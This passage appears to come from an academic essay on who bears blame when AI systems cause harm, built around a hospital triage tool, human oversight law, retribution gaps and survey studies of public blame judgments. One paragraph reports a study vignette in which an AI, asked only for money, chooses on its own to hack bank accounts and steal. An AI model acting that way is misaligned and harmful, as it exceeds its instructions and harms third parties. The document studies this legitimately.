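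Sterz and colleagues compare Article 14 with their own conditions. The ability to override and stop the system provides causal power, and the requirements about understanding it and interpreting its output provide epistemic access. Nothing in the article corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also find the article's list of requirements uneven, since a stop button is very specific while understanding the system's limits could mean many things. The list also omits the system's inputs. A nurse might interpret a low rank correctly and still not know that the receptionist had left out the patient's slurred speech.

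The requirement about overreliance on the system protects the overseer least. A nurse can be fully aware of automation bias and still have only eight seconds to approve each rank. After a death, the hospital might even use the nurse's training against them by pointing out that it had warned everyone not to trust the tool blindly.

Oversight rules can shift blame to operators. For example, if the law requires a human overseer, a provider can design a tool with known weaknesses and rely on that person to catch the errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing AI already falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell them to check the output without giving them the means to do it well. Sterz and colleagues report a concern that oversight may legitimize flawed systems.

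But the Act puts these duties on the provider and the hospital, not on the nurse, and the nurse can cite the words "authority" and "support" in Article 26. A hospital that assigns one nurse to approve a rank every eight seconds has arguably broken the law before anyone is hurt. If a patient then dies, the nurse's lack of time is evidence against the hospital as well as an excuse for the nurse. A doctor who works alone and buys a triage tool has less protection, because that doctor is both the deployer and the overseer.

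The Act also does not determine whom a prosecutor may charge or whom an employer may dismiss. The safety driver in Tempe was prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, and a nurse could be too. To protect overseers more fully, lawmakers could require a hospital to show that a nurse had enough information, time and authority to catch an error before blaming the nurse for missing it. The hospital could still blame a nurse who had all three but was not paying attention.

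Another safeguard, proposed by Ben Green and cited by Sterz and colleagues, would require institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. Before using the tool, the hospital could test this by giving nurses simulated patients, some ranked dangerously low, under the workload of a normal shift. If the nurses missed most of the errors, the board would know that their approval was not a safeguard and that it had to change the job or the tool. If it went ahead without changing either, it would bear most of the blame for the errors the nurses missed.

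## Whether people accept that no one is to blame

Suppose the hospital has tested both its triage tool and its nurses' ability to catch errors, and everyone has taken care, but the tool still ranks the stroke patient too low and the patient dies. Nobody deserves blame, but the family and people who read about the death in the news may still want somebody punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) calls this a *retribution gap*. He expects it to become more common as machines take over more tasks in which people get hurt.

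### A desire without a target

His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomous machines will cause some harms for which nobody deserves punishment.
2. When people learn of a harm, they want to blame and punish somebody for it.
3. So people will sometimes want to blame and punish somebody when nobody deserves it.

The first premise is weaker than the claim Matthias and Sparrow defended. Danaher is concerned with retribution, meaning punishment that people deserve, and he thinks they deserve it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. A retribution gap can therefore exist without a responsibility gap. If the IT staff were slightly careless in their testing, for example, they deserve some blame, but perhaps not the punishment the family wants. Danaher also points out that most sophisticated robots are built by large teams, which raises the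 problem of many hands. De Jong defends the worry on similar grounds, arguing that even when we know which people were involved, it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among them.

Danaher supports the second premise with evidence from psychology. People readily see an agent behind events that had none. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they usually set the punishment by what the offender deserves, not by what would deter others. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen, in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, consider the evidence more mixed, because other psychologists have found that punishment also serves social purposes. In the hospital case, a family that mainly wants to prevent another death might be satisfied once the IT staff have corrected the tool, but a family that wants retribution would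 not.

A believer in retribution could object that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he is concerned about what people will do when they want to punish someone and nobody deserves it. He predicts three effects.

If people want to punish someone when no one is to blame, one risk is scapegoating. The public might turn on a programmer who did nothing wrong, or a company might steer blame towards its robot to protect itself. Another risk is that people lose trust in the law. Some legal theorists think people stop respecting courts whose verdicts depart too far from their own sense of justice, and may then take revenge themselves. The situation could also give critics of retribution an opportunity to argue that if punishment makes no sense after these accidents, the law should aim to reduce harm instead. They can persuade people only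 if the wish to punish can change, whereas trust in the law would suffer most if it can't.

Danaher considers two ways to satisfy the desire to punish. One is to punish the robot. In the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner thrashes his broken-down car with a branch, and people might find some relief in treating a robot the same way. Danaher doubts that this would be enough, since after the 2008 financial crisis the public wanted bankers punished as well as banks fined. He also thinks people would be deceiving themselves, and that companies could exploit this. He cites experiments in which people held a robot more responsible if it looked human, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. A company that wanted its robots to take the blame would therefore have a reason to make them look human and leave their actions unexplained.

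The other is to hold senior managers responsible for their company's robots, as armies hold commanders responsible for their troops. This resembles the blank check that Champagne and Tonkens proposed and has a similar weakness. After the Second World War, a tribunal convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita of crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, and he was executed. Yet communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust. Such a strict rule might also discourage companies from building robots that save lives, and it would be hard to apply to a loose network of developers with no one in charge.

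### Resisting the desire or welcoming the gap

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts that people want retribution but denies that this gives them any reason to carry it out. He adopts an argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman. Anger makes punishment seem right in itself, but Wiegman argues that anger evolved because of its effects, such as deterring people from doing harm. Anger would therefore have evolved whether or not punishment had any value in itself, so the feeling is no evidence that punishment has such value.

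Kraaijeveld recognizes that this argument applies as much to murder as to accidents with robots, and he allows that retribution might have some other justification. The argument therefore adds little to the case against punishing a careful nurse, who should go unpunished simply because the nurse did nothing wrong. It also does not undermine Danaher's predictions, which require only that people desire retribution. Kraaijeveld observes that moral theory plays no part in causing the gap.

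He concludes that the important question is how people should act on these feelings. Drawing on research into implicit bias, he suggests that people rehearse a plan. When they hear that a robot has harmed someone and find nobody to blame, they would remind themselves that retribution is not the right response. This might help somebody who already accepts that nobody is at fault, but it would do nothing for a family convinced the hospital is hiding something.

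Kraaijeveld's main example of misdirected anger comes from Arizona. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had no connection with the crash. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain what motivated the attackers. Even if they wanted revenge for Herzberg's death, the case is an awkward example of a retribution gap, because the safety driver and Uber were both at fault and the attackers could have blamed them instead.

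Danaher later came to see some advantages in having no one to blame. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) starts from choices in which every option leaves some duty unfulfilled. In one of his main examples, medical triage, a doctor has time to save only one of two dying patients, aged 80 and 50. Even if she can defend her choice, the other patient's death may continue to trouble her. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that nothing was lost, handing the decision to someone else, or deciding and living with the burden. Danaher thinks handing the decision to a machine has fewer drawbacks than handing it to a person, presumably because no colleague has to carry the burden instead. But we get this benefit only if we accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the decision. He does not welcome every gap, and he warns that some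 systems make tragic choices harder to bear.

This might justify letting the tool choose between two patients with equally strong claims. It does not apply to the stroke patient, whose low rank was a mistake and not the result of a hard choice. Even in the doctor's case, someone at the hospital may have had to decide whether the tool should consider age, so part of her burden may have moved to that person.

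The doctor's relief may also harm the family. People make sense of an injury partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn who caused it and why. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), AI can disrupt this process, and being unable to make sense of the injury is a second harm to victims. This can happen whether or not responsibility gaps exist. A family might not know how to feel about a death that a machine's error caused, even if an inquiry later shows that an engineer was to blame for the error.

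### Sparrow's case put to the public

Sparrow assumed that people would resist the idea of a morally responsible robot. Kneer and Christen tested this with his example, the bombing of the surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and analysed the answers of 307, excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers.

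In their story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot is an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the rest. Each participant read one version and rated on scales from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and then how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

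Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided moral responsibility differently. The table gives each difference as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.89 would mean the average rating for the human pilot was higher than about 81% of ratings for the AI pilot.

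| Moral responsibility of | Higher when the pilot was | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Human | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| The general | AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Both, averaged | No significant difference | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. This was also true in the US and Germany separately, while in Japan the average was not clearly different from the midpoint. Sparrow's assumption therefore seems wrong, at least about how people answer such questions.

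Participants held the pilot less responsible and seem to have shifted that responsibility to the general. The average for the two hardly changed, and it was above the midpoint in every country. With this sample size, a medium-sized difference in the average would almost certainly have shown up, but a small one might not have.

The 2023 draft of Kneer and Christen's paper misdescribes one of these results. Its conclusion says that people tend to partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command who work with an autonomous system instead of another human. But the draft's own chart shows that participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent a human pilot. They did hold him less responsible for sending the AI than they held the human pilot for dropping the bomb. This does not show that working with AI excuses him, because sending an aircraft to attack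 a factory and deliberately bombing prisoners are very different acts.

Kneer and Christen also conclude that Danaher's hypothesis seems to be correct. They reason that if the public agreed with philosophers who believe in responsibility gaps, the ratings for the general and the AI would have been close to 1. But the participants may have rejected the philosophers' premises. Someone who thinks the general was reckless to send EMEX2 into battle is blaming a person they believe is guilty. Danaher's argument is about a desire for retribution that persists when nobody deserves it. The researchers would have had to ask about punishment to find that desire, and they did not. They also did not ask about the programmers, so it is unclear how much responsibility participants would have assigned them.

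### Knowledge, tasks and broken rules

EMEX2 decided to kill people who had surrendered, whereas a triage tool makes no such decision. Whether people would also blame the tool depends on why they blame machines at all. They may do so because they think the machine knew what it was doing. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this on 513 people in the US with a story about a potato farm. Jarvis, who manages the fields, uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The versions differ in whether Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knows about the pollution, and whether Jarvis is lucky with the weather. Many people fall seriously ill in a dry season, but nobody does in a rainy one.

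Participants blamed Jarvis much more if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and no other factor made nearly as much difference. They attributed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company, though they still blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee in most versions. But the story said that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. The result is better evidence that people apply the familiar rule that knowledge increases blame to a robot in a story than that they believe real robots know things.

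A follow-up experiment separated these explanations better by varying what the robot could understand. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people that the robot, Jarvis, was aware of a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater and used the fertilizer anyway. The simplest version of Jarvis had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced version understood pollution and human health and could reason about what people think and feel, and the most advanced also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two and were much less likely to say that it knew it was putting people at risk. Adding emotions made no clear difference.

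Kneer and Stuart conclude that the ability to reason about other minds makes a robot seem blameworthy. However, the second robot gained that ability together with the concepts of pollution and health, so either could explain the change in blame. A triage tool that sorts symptoms without a concept of death would be more like the simplest Jarvis, and people might blame it relatively little.

They also suggest that a company can shift blame onto a sufficiently advanced robot. Participants tended to blame the farming company less when its robot was more advanced, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). They gave clearer answers about whether the company had acted wrongly, and judged it more harshly for using the simplest robot. This may not mean that blame moved to the more advanced robots, because it is more careless to put a machine in charge of fertilizer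 if it does not understand pollution. A hospital would likewise be more at fault for installing a tool that could not recognize an emergency.

People judge real court decisions somewhat differently. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) used records of Florida defendants whom a risk-assessment program had scored. In two surveys of about 200 people each, participants read about bail cases in which either an AI program or a human judge gave advice or made the decision. They then rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility.

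Participants blamed AI and human judges to a similar degree, but they gave blame and liability their lowest ratings for both, so the similarity mostly reflects their reluctance to blame either. They agreed most strongly that whoever gave the advice or made the decision, human or machine, should justify it. They also saw human judges as having more authority than AI, more of the necessary skills and more of a duty to protect defendants' rights or prevent new crimes.

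When a human and a machine both contribute to a harm, blaming one may reduce the blame placed on the other. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. In the first two studies, participants placed more blame on an agent that had broken a norm than on one that had not, and it made no difference whether that agent was the human or the machine. In the third, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

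People in this last study seem to have treated blame as something to divide up. That conflicts with Kiener's view that each contributor can be fully responsible for the same harm, though he was writing about answerability rather than blame. Dividing blame could also be unfair. Suppose a triage tool misses a stroke because of a flaw, and the nurse ignores the patient's drooping face. The flaw doesn't excuse the nurse, but people who divide blame might blame the nurse less because of it. They might also be too lenient about the flaw once they learn what the nurse did.

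### What a rating of blame means

A participant who gives a robot 5 out of 7 for blame might think it deserves resentment, might only mean that it caused the harm, or might be speaking loosely, as people do when they blame the weather for a late train. It's hard to tell which from the rating alone, although the experiments give some clues.

Kneer and Christen asked participants about causal responsibility first, partly so that they would keep it separate from moral responsibility, and the average ratings differed. This suggests that participants' moral ratings were not just reports of what caused the harm. In the bail surveys, blame and causation were closely related, but we would expect this even of considered blame, because people blame someone for a harm only if they think that person helped to cause it. Lima and colleagues found that participants gave human and AI decision-makers similar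 ratings as causes but praised the humans more, which is harder to explain by causation alone.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people speak loosely when they say that a robot knows something. Participants could say that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information about it or that he was aware of it. If they meant it loosely, they should have preferred the quotation marks or the more cautious wording for the robot. Participants did not, and their answers followed the same pattern for the robot as for the employee and the company. This is some evidence against the loose reading, but not everyone reads quotation marks as ironic, and people can use "aware" as loosely as "knew".

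One strange result from Stuart and Kneer suggests that participants did not blame the robot quite as they would a person. When the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it *less* if people fell ill than if nobody did. The researchers favour the explanation that when there are real victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. The effect was only just statistically significant, and a similar tendency when the robot did not know was not significant. If the effect is real, how much people blame a machine when no one is harmed may not reliably predict whom they would blame after a death.

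The liability ratings in the bail surveys are another reason for caution. Participants rated how far they agreed that the AI program should compensate people harmed by its decision, and held it about as liable as a human judge. A program has no money, so some participants may have meant that the court or the developer should pay, and others may not have thought about who would. Kneer and Christen similarly allow that people may treat a machine as if it had intentions, without believing that it does, because that is an easy way to understand its behavior.

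The ratings could still help a hospital predict whom people will name when they hear about a death, but Danaher's argument requires more than that. A family that sincerely blamed the triage tool might be content to see the hospital switch it off. Its desire for retribution would then have a target, though a misguided one. If the family only meant that the tool had failed, it might keep looking for a person to punish. Neither Kneer and Christen nor Lima and colleagues asked participants whether blaming the machine was enough for them. A more informative study would describe a death in which everyone took care, let participants answer that it was an accident, and ask those who did whether they still wanted somebody punished.

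## How people assign blame under different control architectures

Researchers varied the machine's characteristics in the stories about EMEX2 and Jarvis. A hospital can more easily change the human oversight of its triage tool, for example by having a nurse approve each rank. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments that tested whether such changes affect whom people hold responsible. It is an anonymized conference abstract, but the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's 2026 conference (ESPP 2026) lists a poster with the same title by Ritsaart Reimann and Markus Kneer.

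### Two experiments on triage

Participants read a version of the triage story, in which the tool wrongly gives a patient a low rank and the patient dies. They then rated how morally responsible the tool, the nurse, the IT staff and the board were.

In the first experiment, 260 people each read one version of the story, with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of it. In the second, 520 people each read one of six versions, which combined the same three positions with a tool that either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions.

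| Who was rated | In the loop compared with on it | Out of the loop compared with the other two | Tracking and tracing met compared with unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Very similar | *d* above 1.39 | No detectable effect |
| IT staff | Very similar | *d* above 0.73 | Partial η² = 0.021 |
| Board | Very similar | *d* above 0.73 | Partial η² = 0.034 |
| AI tool | Effectively the same | Effectively the same | No detectable effect |

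The differences in the third column are very large for the nurse and medium to large for the IT staff and the board, by the usual benchmarks for Cohen's *d*.

The abstract does not state the direction of these differences. The natural guess is that participants held the nurse less responsible when the tool ran without human review, and the IT staff and the board more responsible for letting it run that way. The reported figures fit the opposite pattern equally well, so any conclusion that depends on the direction is provisional.

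The last column uses *partial eta squared*, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for once the effects of the other factors are set aside:

partial η² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

SS, or "sum of squares", is a measure of variation. SS(effect) is the variation due to whether the tool met the two conditions, and SS(error) is the variation among people who read the same version. A value of 0.034 means that tracking and tracing account for 3.4% of the variation in the board's ratings that the loop positions do not explain.

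The effects on the IT staff and the board are between small and medium by common benchmarks, so Reimann and Kneer's description of them as "pronounced" is too strong. Researchers commonly treat an eta squared of 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. With two groups of equal size, the reported values correspond to a *d* of about 0.29 for the IT staff and 0.38 for the board. Both effects are statistically significant, but that only means chance is an unlikely explanation for them.

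The abstract concludes that design failures "shift blame higher up the decision-making chain", so participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the tool failed the two conditions. "Shift" is misleading, because ratings of the nurse did not detectably fall.

### What the similar ratings can show

Reimann and Kneer point out that scholars and regulators put a lot of weight on whether a human is in or on the loop, whereas laypeople seem largely insensitive to the distinction. This may well be right, but the first experiment could not have ruled out a small difference. If its three groups were the same size, each had about 87 people. Even if two such groups gave identical average ratings, the true difference between them could plausibly be as large as a *d* of 0.3 in either direction, which is about the size of the effect on the IT staff that the abstract calls pronounced.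 The second experiment found the same general pattern with twice as many people, so a large difference between the two positions is unlikely.

The finding that tracking and tracing made no difference to the nurse's ratings is firmer, because about 260 people read each kind of story. With that many readers, an effect much larger than a *d* of 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with the result. But the abstract reports no direct test of whether the conditions affected the board's ratings more than the nurse's. Without that test, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, even if only one of them is significant.

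The design also leaves open which condition mattered, because the tool either met both or failed both. Participants may have been reacting to the tool's failure to respond to the right reasons, to the lack of anyone who understood it, or to both. Testing Veluwenkamp's view that tracing alone settles who is responsible would require an experiment that varied the two conditions separately.

Both experiments used the same scenario, a death in a hospital. People may expect a nurse to look after patients whatever the software does, and they might judge a bank clerk or a soldier differently. According to the abstract, there are further scenarios and control architectures, with 3,700 participants in total, which should show how far the pattern extends.

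### Who seemed to have a choice

The ratings may be similar because people mainly consider whether the nurse could have changed the result. A nurse who has to approve a rank could have refused, and a nurse who can override it could have stepped in. Four experiments by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, support this explanation. Observers blamed a person more for an AI's mistake if the person had the option of taking control, even without the time or ability to use it, as in some self-driving car crashes.

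Blame also depends on who chose the harmful action. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts for its user. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to steal it, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal.

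People may also think that a human has more freedom than an AI, even when nothing they are told suggests it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants were not told which member was at fault. They held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being the human themselves.

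Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy. Participants who saw the AI as less autonomous tended to blame the human more, though this is a correlation and the studies were not preregistered. If the explanation is right, adding an AI to a team can increase the blame on the person working beside it, a pattern that resembles a moral crumple zone.

This fits the triage results if the nurse seemed to participants to have a choice in the first two positions but not in the third. It does not explain why design failures left ratings of the nurse unchanged. Carro and Lagnado, by contrast, found that participants held the user less responsible when the story included a negligent developer, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The triage stories always included the IT staff and the board, so participants may have taken them into account from the start.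 They may also have thought that a nurse has the same duty to a patient even when someone else designed a bad tool.

### How overseers judge themselves

Unlike the triage participants, who judged a nurse they had read about, the 274 participants in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) oversaw a simulated delivery drone and then judged themselves. They watched ten short videos from the drone. In each one, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a second system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

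In the first nine rounds, the remaining actions always included the correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not detectably differ. People with one option also had a weaker sense of having caused, understood or foreseen the crash. Their judgments therefore roughly followed the control and epistemic conditions.

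They also did better in the first nine rounds, but this is weak evidence of skill, because the software had already found the right action and they could go wrong only by not taking it. Narrowing six options to two brought no detectable improvement. The group with no real choice left was the only one that performed better and the only one that felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases, since the person adds little and can hardly be responsible for the result.

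According to the paper's abstract, participants' ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change with the number of options. But the results section reports a significant overall difference (H = 11.35, *p* < .01) on the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking all the ratings, and specifically a difference between people with one option and people with six. The results section is more reliable here because it gives the actual test. Still, the number of options accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ranked ratings of the AI, compared with about 36% for participants' ratings of themselves. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

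In the tenth round of the experiment, no action could have saved the drone, whether people had one option or six. Yet people who had chosen among several actions felt more responsible than people who had been given only one. This was reasonable from their point of view, since some of the actions looked plausible and they could not know that all would fail. But it means a designer could make overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn about this and repeat the view of Sterz and colleagues that such pseudo-choices do not make anyone morally responsible.

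The measure is also ambiguous, because "I was responsible for the crash" could mean either "I caused it" or "I deserve blame for it". Faas and colleagues also asked participants how much they were to blame, but do not report the answers. The participants had nothing real at stake, and probably few of them had flown a drone. Outsiders may also judge overseers less leniently than the overseers judged themselves. In one of the studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave a human who worked with an AI an average of 64 points when that human was somebody else, but 56 when they imagined being that person.

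### Comparing the public with the philosophers

The philosophical accounts and the public probably agree about the nurse's responsibility at the extremes of control. Sterz and colleagues hold an overseer responsible only if that person has enough causal power, knowledge and self-control. A nurse out of the loop cannot affect a rank and so does not meet this standard. If participants blamed that nurse less, they were right to. They also had good reason to treat nurses in the loop and on the loop alike. Baum and Laux show that approving a rank and failing to override one are different causal roles, but either can be a serious failure of care.

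Philosophical accounts and public judgment are more likely to disagree about a nurse who is formally in control but has only eight seconds to approve each triage rank. On the philosophical accounts, the lack of time is an excuse. The findings of Arnestad and colleagues suggest that many observers would still blame the nurse for having a button to press. Neither triage experiment varied the nurse's time or information separately, so they can't show how much either affects blame for a triage death.

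Whether a badly designed tool should excuse the nurse depends on what the nurse could see. If the patient's face was drooping on one side, the nurse should have acted regardless of how the tool worked, and participants were right not to reduce the blame. If the nurse had no sign of a stroke and reasonably trusted a tool that nobody understood, the nurse is in much the same position as Herbert, the executive who relied on an accredited hiring tool. Participants would then be too harsh if they blamed this nurse as much as one who ignored a warning about the tool.

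The public's view of the IT staff is closer to what philosophers recommend. Köhler would ask whether the designers tested the tool properly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether any of them understood its limits and their own responsibility for it. Participants blamed the IT staff more when the tool failed the tracking and tracing conditions. But a tracking failure is not always a designer's fault, since even a careful team can miss a flaw.

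Participants also blamed the board more when the tool failed the conditions, and this effect was slightly larger than for the IT staff. This makes sense if the board bought a tool without checking that anyone understood it. It is harder to justify blaming the board more just because it took the nurse out of the loop, if participants did that. On the philosophical accounts, the board's reason for its decision, such as saving money or the results of careful trials, matters more than the nurse's resulting position.

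Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing because they thought a person's position in the loop was a poor guide to control. The participants' ratings, however, depended more on position than on tracking and tracing. Taking the human out of the loop changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board about twice as much as failing both the tracking and tracing conditions did, and the difference was far larger for the nurse. But position is easy to grasp from a short story, while readers have to work out for themselves why it matters that nobody understood the tool. People might judge differently after an inquiry that spent a week explaining the design failures.

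Philosophers who think a triage tool cannot deserve blame would give it none in any version. People's ratings of the tool hardly changed between versions, but the abstract gives no averages, so they may have consistently blamed it a little or a lot. Any blame people place on a machine becomes a practical problem when a court has to divide fault only among people and organizations.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping in which criminals cloned a woman's voice from her videos. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked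 them to divide the fault again.

When the AI's share of the blame was reassigned, some of it went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The more obvious party to take that share is the company that deployed the AI, if it was careless. A jury in the triage case might similarly move the tool's share to the nurse, or to a patient who had described the symptoms badly. Under contributory negligence, which some American states still apply, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives no compensation.

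## Why an allocation of blame must be seen to be fair

An arrangement for assigning blame has *normative adequacy* if it assigns responsibility to those who deserve it, to the degree they deserve it. It has *perceived adequacy* if the people it affects believe it assigns responsibility fairly. An arrangement can have either one without the other. A jury that shifts the triage tool's share of the blame to the patient treats the patient unfairly, even if everyone in the courtroom is content with the verdict. A hospital may correctly find that nobody was at fault, and the family may still believe the hospital is covering something up.

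A similar distinction applies to *legitimacy*. In the moral sense, an authority is legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that others should accept. In the other sense, which social scientists usually trace to Max Weber, it is legitimate if people believe it has this right. The psychologist Tom Tyler uses the second sense in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006), where he defines legitimacy as a "psychological property" that leads people to believe an authority or arrangement is proper and just. In this sense, a court's legitimacy depends on whether people trust it, regardless of whether it is corrupt or honest.

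*In the loop, out of sync* argues that governing AI requires more than normative adequacy. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Governing AI well requires people to comply with the rules willingly and to trust those who apply them.
2. Whether people do so depends partly on whether they think the rules are fair.
3. People tend to think that an allocation of blame is unfair if it seems arbitrary or they cannot see the reasons for it.
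4. So an arrangement that assigns blame correctly may still fail to govern AI well.

The first premise is more plausible for some people than for others. A large AI company may obey a rule it considers unfair because the fine for breaking it would be ruinous. The hospital depends much more on its nurses' goodwill, because if a nurse notices a dangerously low rank in time, nobody else may know about the error unless the nurse reports it. A nurse who has watched the hospital dismiss a colleague for reasons nobody could understand may decide not to report it.

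### Whether fair treatment makes people comply

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from research on the police and the courts. In a 2009 lecture, *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, Tyler argued that threatening people with punishment is an expensive and weak way to make them obey the law. The authorities have to catch offenders first, and people who obey a police officer in the street often go back to what they were doing once the officer leaves. In his comparison of possible influences on compliance, people's belief in the law's legitimacy and their own moral values both predicted compliance better than their estimate of the risk of punishment. He also thinks threats cannot produce active help, such as residents reporting crimes.

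Tyler's theory is that *procedural justice*, or how fairly authorities treat people and make decisions, makes people see the authorities as legitimate and therefore obey them. But the correlation he found might have other causes. Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, describe an objection by the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep that the influence might run the other way. People who already respect the police may judge the same traffic stop to be fairer, and people who obey the law may think better of those who enforce it. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* describes an earlier exchange, from 1991, about whether people's views of fair procedure affect their compliance with unpopular Supreme Court rulings, and finds that neither side had conclusive evidence of what caused what.

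Some experimental evidence supports Tyler. Posch, in a thesis drawing on a randomized trial in Scotland and several online experiments, concludes that procedural justice has a central causal role. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer research and were still not convinced that fair treatment by the police reduces crime. They did find encouraging evidence that community policing with elements of procedural justice improves people's opinion of the police. They recommend valuing procedural justice for its own sake and making more modest predictions about compliance.

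The second premise therefore seems safer to rely on for trust than for compliance. Applying it to AI requires a further step, because a nurse's relationship with an employer differs from a driver's with a traffic officer. The hospital could reasonably expect a fair procedure to increase cooperation somewhat, but it can't use research on policing to predict by how much.

The third premise is easy to accept for allocations that seem arbitrary, since seeming arbitrary is close to seeming unfair. *In the loop, out of sync* also applies it to allocations that people find unintuitive, which is more doubtful. People live with many unintuitive rules, such as the one that makes a careful employer pay for an employee's carelessness. Tyler's theory gives a reason to expect this, because it emphasizes how an authority reaches its decision. If he is right, the hospital can reach a verdict that differs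 from the blame ratings people give in surveys, as long as people respect how it reached that verdict.

### What people are owed

Even if fair procedures had no effect on compliance, many people would still think it wrong for a hospital to blame a nurse without giving reasons or letting the nurse reply. This argument for openness does not depend on what openness achieves.

In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, said that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", now a well-known maxim of English law. A motorcyclist had appealed against his conviction for dangerous driving after a collision. The magistrates' acting clerk belonged to a law firm that represented the other side in a claim for damages over the same collision, and he had left the courtroom with the magistrates when they went to consider their verdict. They had not consulted him,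 but the court quashed the conviction anyway.

A hospital could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the board member who pushed for the triage tool chairs the inquiry into the stroke patient's death, and the inquiry blames the nurse. Even if the finding is correct, the nurse has no good reason to believe it, and the reasoning in the *Sussex* case implies that someone else should look at the evidence again.

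English courts now decide whether a tribunal appears biased by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, so the maxim does not require the public to agree with the verdict. The same test is useful for blame because it sets aside the opinions of people who know nothing about the case but still requires the hospital to satisfy an outside observer.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended a related requirement, the *publicity condition*, which says that a society's principles of justice should be ones that everyone could know it follows and that would still work if everyone did know. Suppose the board privately agrees to have nurses approve every rank so that it has someone to blame. This arrangement works only while the nurses are unaware of it, so it fails Rawls's test. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society,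 but extending his test to a hospital seems fair, since nurses and patients also have to live under rules that others made.

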